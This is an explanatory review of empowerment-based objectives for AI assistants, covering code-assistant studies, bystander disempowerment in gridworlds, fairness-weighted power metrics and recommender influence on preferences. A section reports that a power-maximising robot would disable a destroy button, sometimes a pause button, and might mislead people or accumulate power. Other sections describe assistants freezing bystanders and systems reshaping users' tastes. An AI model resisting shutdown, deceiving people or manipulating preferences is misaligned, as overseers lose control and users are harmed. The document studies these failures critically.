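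The researchers then asked 18 people to work on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with two assistants in random order. One assistant used the stopping rule. The other was the same model without training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen participants said they preferred the first, and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant.

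The assistant with the stopping rule also made far fewer suggestions than the other assistant, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. The acceptance rates imply that people accepted, on average, about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. So its main advantage may have been that it interrupted less. An assistant trained on pieces of fixed length would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the stopping rule from that of training in general. The study also used $\eta = 4$, which allows suggestions with an overall probability as low as 6%, so this assistant's suggestions went well beyond the obvious.

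Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, but not whether they solved more problems. Preference is weak evidence that an assistant leaves people in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

### What a person can do and understand

A score based on a person's options must also account for what that person is able to do. Suppose a robot gives Alice a heating panel with 1,024 settings but no labels, and she only understands "on" and "off". The standard definition, which assumes the best possible use of the controls, gives her 10 bits of empowerment, but in practice she has 1 bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard measure for leaving out people's limited rationality and whether they can attain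 their goals.

Effective empowerment would correctly give her 1 bit, but it would also ignore a fire extinguisher that she knows how to use and has never needed. To count the extinguisher but not the unlabelled settings, a designer has to ask what she would manage to do if she tried. The measure based on a list of goals that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed, does this. With $C(s,g)$ as Alice's probability of attaining goal $g$ from state $s$ (with an optional discount for delay), her power is

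$$\log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Because the exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, it favours reliable abilities over uncertain ones. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who is certain to attain one goal scores 0, while a person with a 50% chance at each of two goals scores −1. The 1,024 settings would add nothing unless Alice could use them for something on the list.

$C(s,g)$ depends on the robot's model of how Alice would pursue each goal, including goals she has never had. If she can't follow the instructions on the extinguisher but the model predicts that she can, the robot will wrongly treat her as safe. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They also suggest using records of how people fare with an assistant to compare how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often they would have attained it by chance.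 This check could reveal that users of an existing product are losing control, but only over goals that some of them have already pursued.

### Weights on other people's values

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put what the designer knows about other people directly into the agent's objective. They start with a set of value functions. Each function $V$ gives the total reward that somebody could expect from a state, given that person's aims, abilities and usual behaviour. The designer assigns each function a probability $P(V)$. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its final reward is

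$$\alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where $r$ is its own reward for the last step, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of its own reward and of other people's prospects.

This is close to the average over random goals, but it uses $P(V)$ instead of an arbitrary goal distribution, and the person's expected result instead of the best the agent could do. The functions can describe several people or one person whose wishes are uncertain. As with Arrow's probabilities, the designer can give a high weight to a medicine that Alice will probably need. The functions can also reflect that she cannot open the bottle by herself.

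Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a grid where two agents each had to collect materials and build a box in a factory. The agents shared one key, and whichever left with it locked the other out. The first agent learned with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and different values of $\alpha_2$, while the second followed fixed rules. In this test both agents worked at the same time, and the first received a share of the second's reward as it came in.

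| $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Raising the coefficient above 1 only changes which agent waits, and the combined reward stays at −58. In a version where the agents took turns, a high coefficient led the first agent to carry extra materials for the second, which could have fetched them itself for the same penalty or a smaller one. A small coefficient can therefore prevent large, careless harm, provided the agent knows what the other needs.

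The designer can also change how the agent combines the value functions. In another example, several agents enter a room from different sides to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If it maximises the average value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it maximises the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the longest walk for any of the others is as short as possible. If it counts losses but not gains, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would harm one of the others. Maximising the lowest value does not require exact probabilities, but it gives a very unlikely wish as much influence as a likely one.

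Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer could get the distribution over value functions by observing people, asking many of them, or running simulations, but they do not develop a method. They also warn that a designer who uses the wrong distribution may believe that a policy protects people's wellbeing when it does not.

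## The options of bystanders and of many people

An assistant that maximises Alice's options has no reason to protect anyone else's. Suppose she shares the house with Dan, and boxes block the hallway. Her robot clears a path for her by stacking the boxes in front of Dan's door. This raises her empowerment and lowers his, but the robot's reward depends only on hers.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place, with the same user and the same bystander. At every step they measure the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few actions. With $J_B$ as the discounted total over a run, the bystander's loss is

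$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained}).$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

This measure can detect losses that reachability misses. Suppose Dan uses a wheelchair, and Alice's robot pushes him through eight rooms in a fixed order regardless of what he asks for. He still gets to every room, but his requests carry no information about where he will be next. If he could steer to any of the eight himself, his choices could carry up to 3 bits of that information.

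Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the loss occurs. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, with later steps discounted. Suppose its other effects raise the bystander's empowerment by at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ in total. If $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$, the bystander loses empowerment overall. For example, if $\eta$ is 2, each trade-off lowers Dan's empowerment by 2 bits and all other effects raise it by at most 3 bits, he ends up with at least 1 bit less.

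The theorem is close to an accounting identity, since $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ has to cover every offsetting effect and correct for double counting, because a drop in future empowerment at one step can include the drops at later steps. It is still useful for locating the problem in the assistant's choices. For example, a doorway that the robot could block harms Dan only if the robot blocks it more often than the reference assistant would.

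### Rates in generated gridworlds

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a suite of small gridworlds in which a user and a bystander each plan a route to a goal square. Whoever arrives gets a point, and a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes that may block their way.

A program generated 100 layouts on a 5-by-5 grid for each of four sets of abilities. The researchers compared two trained assistants. One maximises the user's effective empowerment over three steps. The other infers the user's current goal and helps with it (although an appendix suggests that it can observe the goal directly). Neither gets a reward for the bystander's options. The reference assistant acts at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

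| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no clear difference while the assistant could move only neighbouring boxes. It mattered a lot once the assistant could move any box, and even more once it could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment estimate already assumes that other people move at random, so an assistant that uses it has less to gain from freezing anyone.

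In the layouts with the most disempowerment, one assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it.

In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by luck. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would lose nothing. The random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes when it can, which makes it easier to beat in the last row and may partly explain the 27%.

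The overall range of 27% to 96% is also hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the researchers applied it that way, an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%, and only one rate in the table is far above that. The layouts are also atypical, since the program starts the user boxed in and keeps the spare boxes off the bystander's first route. The bystander therefore tends to begin with more to lose. The contrast between the two objectives in the last two rows is much better evidence, because it does not depend on how large a loss must be to count.

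One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts in which people need a key to enter their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each can take.

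### A fair total of human power

A plain sum of people's power counts each bit equally, whoever holds it. If Alice and Dan have 3 bits each, a robot that maximises the sum would give Alice 6 bits even if that left Dan with 1. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a total that penalises such inequality and suggested it as the main objective for a general-purpose AI system. They revised the proposal a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

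The calculation starts with the previous section's measure of one person's power, $I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C^\zeta$, where $C$ is the person's chance of attaining goal $g$, allowing for their mistakes and discounted by a factor of $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. A goal can be any set of states the person might want to bring about.

To combine people, the robot calculates

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

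where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each give $P = 2$. If one has 6 bits and the other has 1, $P$ falls to 0.96, although the plain sum rises from 6 to 7.

The last step combines the values of $P$ at all future times $u$ and averages over what might happen:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

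This $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem about bystanders. A positive $\eta$ favours steady power over time. For example, with $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, two periods with $P = 2$ are better than a period with 4 followed by one with 0. A positive $\rho$ discourages uncertainty. The robot chooses actions with a high $L$ more often than others, but does not always choose the one with the highest $L$, in case the metric has missed something important.

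Most of these formulas follow from requirements on how the robot should rank situations. All goals count equally, as do all people. Adding a goal that a person cannot attain leaves their power unchanged. Making a likely goal more certain at the expense of an unlikely one increases their power. Shifting some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. A person with unlimited power adds nothing. Delaying everyone's goals equally does not change which of two situations ranks higher.

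The formula for $C$ is the simplest of those that meet these requirements, and the designer still has to choose $\gamma_h$, $\gamma_r$, $\zeta$, $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$.

The value of $\xi$ determines how well the robot protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham used $\xi = 1$ in 2025. With that value, if everybody starts with 1 bit, no gain for one other person can make up for reducing somebody to 0 bits, but raising two others above 2 bits each can. To rule out such a trade no matter how much a million others gain, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. The robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power.

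### What such a robot would do

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out the robot's behaviour in several small models. In one, Alice wants one item from a menu of $k$, and she is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick it as any other particular item. Her power is greatest when

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

This robot stops adding items before the menu overwhelms Alice, whereas one that maximised standard empowerment would keep adding them. But it stops rather late. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, it offers 19 items, and Alice gets the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five items, she would get it 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4.

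In another model, Alice orders one of two tasks and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, her ability to get the task she wants is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. Heitzig and Potham originally concluded that it would ask twice, because their formula did not discount the successful round. The robot also has a reason to make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons, because Alice can plan better when she knows how it will react.

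The robot's behavior when people can switch it off is less reassuring. It usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because that would permanently end its help to people. It also disables the pause button if its help adds a lot to Alice's power and it expects her to pause it too often. In a simulation where its help raised her power from 90 to 100, it left the pause button working only if her chance of pausing it at any step was below about 1 in 11.

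That figure seems too generous, because the calculation raises power to an exponent where the metric uses powers of two. Under the metric, with $\xi\eta = 1$ and very little discounting, a robot whose help adds $d$ bits prefers no buttons to a pause button once that chance exceeds about $1/(2^d - 1)$. In the earlier example, Alice could reach eight rooms with help and two without, so $d$ is 2 and the limit is one in three. If the robot adds 10 bits, the limit is about one in 1,000. A more useful robot therefore takes the button away at a lower chance of being paused.

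The proposal lists other likely behaviours without proving that they would occur. The robot might mislead people about one another if the truth would lead to a worse outcome for everybody. It might also gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research that only it can fully understand.

The only experiment so far is in the 2025 paper. A robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, and a locked door kept the person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because there was only one person, the experiment could not test how the robot shares power between people. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing to a follow-up.

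### Weights without anyone's actual goals

The robot never guesses what Alice or Dan wants, but someone has to list the goals each might have, and every goal on a list counts equally. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges in an appendix that this can distort the result, because some goals have many more variations than others. The room with a dial and a vase had the same problem. When there are several people, the problem also affects whom the robot helps.

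Suppose the designer lists 64 possible goals for Dan, one for each volume setting on his stereo, but only four for Alice. If both can attain everything on their lists, Dan has 6 bits of power and Alice has 2. With $\xi = 1$, a small increase in her power then counts 16 times as much as the same increase in his, purely because of how the designer described his stereo. The appendix suggests making every possible state a goal instead, which gives everyone the same list but doesn't solve the problem with the dial.

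The robot also weights people's possible goals when it predicts what they will do. To work out Alice's chance of a quiet evening, it must predict Dan's behaviour, which it does by averaging over the goals he might have. Heitzig and Potham draw these goals uniformly. If Dan in fact plays the piano every night, the robot will overestimate Alice's power.

The 2026 paper also mentions a compromise in which the robot starts with equal weights and updates them as it learns what people want. This would help in cases like the medicine one, where some goals are much more likely than others.

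### Goals that the system changes

A system can keep every option open and still influence which one people want. Suppose Bob can watch nature documentaries, which are worth 6 to him when he wants them, or conspiracy videos, which are worth 10 when he wants those. At first he wants documentaries nine times out of ten. After months of recommendations, he wants conspiracy videos nine times out of ten. The option score gives the two equal, fixed weights, so it is 8 both before and after the change.

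Both kinds of video are still available, so the score with fixed weights stays at 8 and the system gets no penalty. If the weights follow Bob's tastes, the score rises from 6.4 to 9.6, which gives the system a reason to change his tastes. Fixed weights remove that reason, but they don't stop the system from changing his tastes by accident or in pursuit of some other reward.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, without any attempt to persuade them.

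Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. One response is to serve only the preferences the person had at the start. This can go wrong, as they show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

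Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system with a short horizon gains nothing from slow persuasion, but it also doesn't account for delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, is the best choice for a system that plans only one step ahead, because users lose trust in the recommendations only later.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If several policies pass, the system must pick one it can't improve under one of these reward functions without making it worse under another. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because that would be worse than doing nothing under his original preferences. A tutoring system might pass if the student would be glad of the lessons both before and after taking them.

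They acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes. Random goals would make this much more likely, because a designer who used them as stand-ins for a person's future tastes might include both a reward function and its exact opposite. Any policy that gains under one loses under the other, so it fails. Foster's ranking of menus had the same problem when the list contained every conceivable taste.

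Kanwal and Tran object that the test is too conservative to be practical. They would let the system pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, within five constraints. The system should not set the person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values. The person should still endorse what happened in retrospect. The system should not add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences, and it should not change those preferences too much or too quickly. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should give more priority to keeping their options open.

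Bob's case shows why asking for endorsement is not enough, since he likes the videos by the end. The rule about factual errors would probably catch conspiracy videos, but it would not catch a system that moved him from tennis to golf just by what it chose to show him. That leaves the limit on influence, which Kanwal and Tran base on the distance

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

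Here $\theta_t$ describes the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ is a baseline. The distance at each step and the total distance over time must both stay below a limit.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss large changes. If a system is equally likely to push Bob towards either of two opposite extremes, his average preferences may match the baseline, making the distance zero. A designer could avoid this by comparing the full range of outcomes instead.

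The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and they admit that no intervention is a poor baseline for somebody with an addiction. They do not say how large the limits should be, and they present the framework as a sketch, without experiments.

Kanwal and Tran's last constraint comes closest to the idea of preserving options. They want it to cover people's beliefs and preferences as well as the outside world, so that an uncertain system avoids narrowing what Bob could still come to believe or value. If the videos made him unlikely ever to enjoy a documentary again, that could count as a loss even though every documentary was still available. They do not give a formula. Counting the preferences he could still develop would repeat the problem in the case of the family deciding whether to have a child, because any firm conviction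 would then count as a loss.
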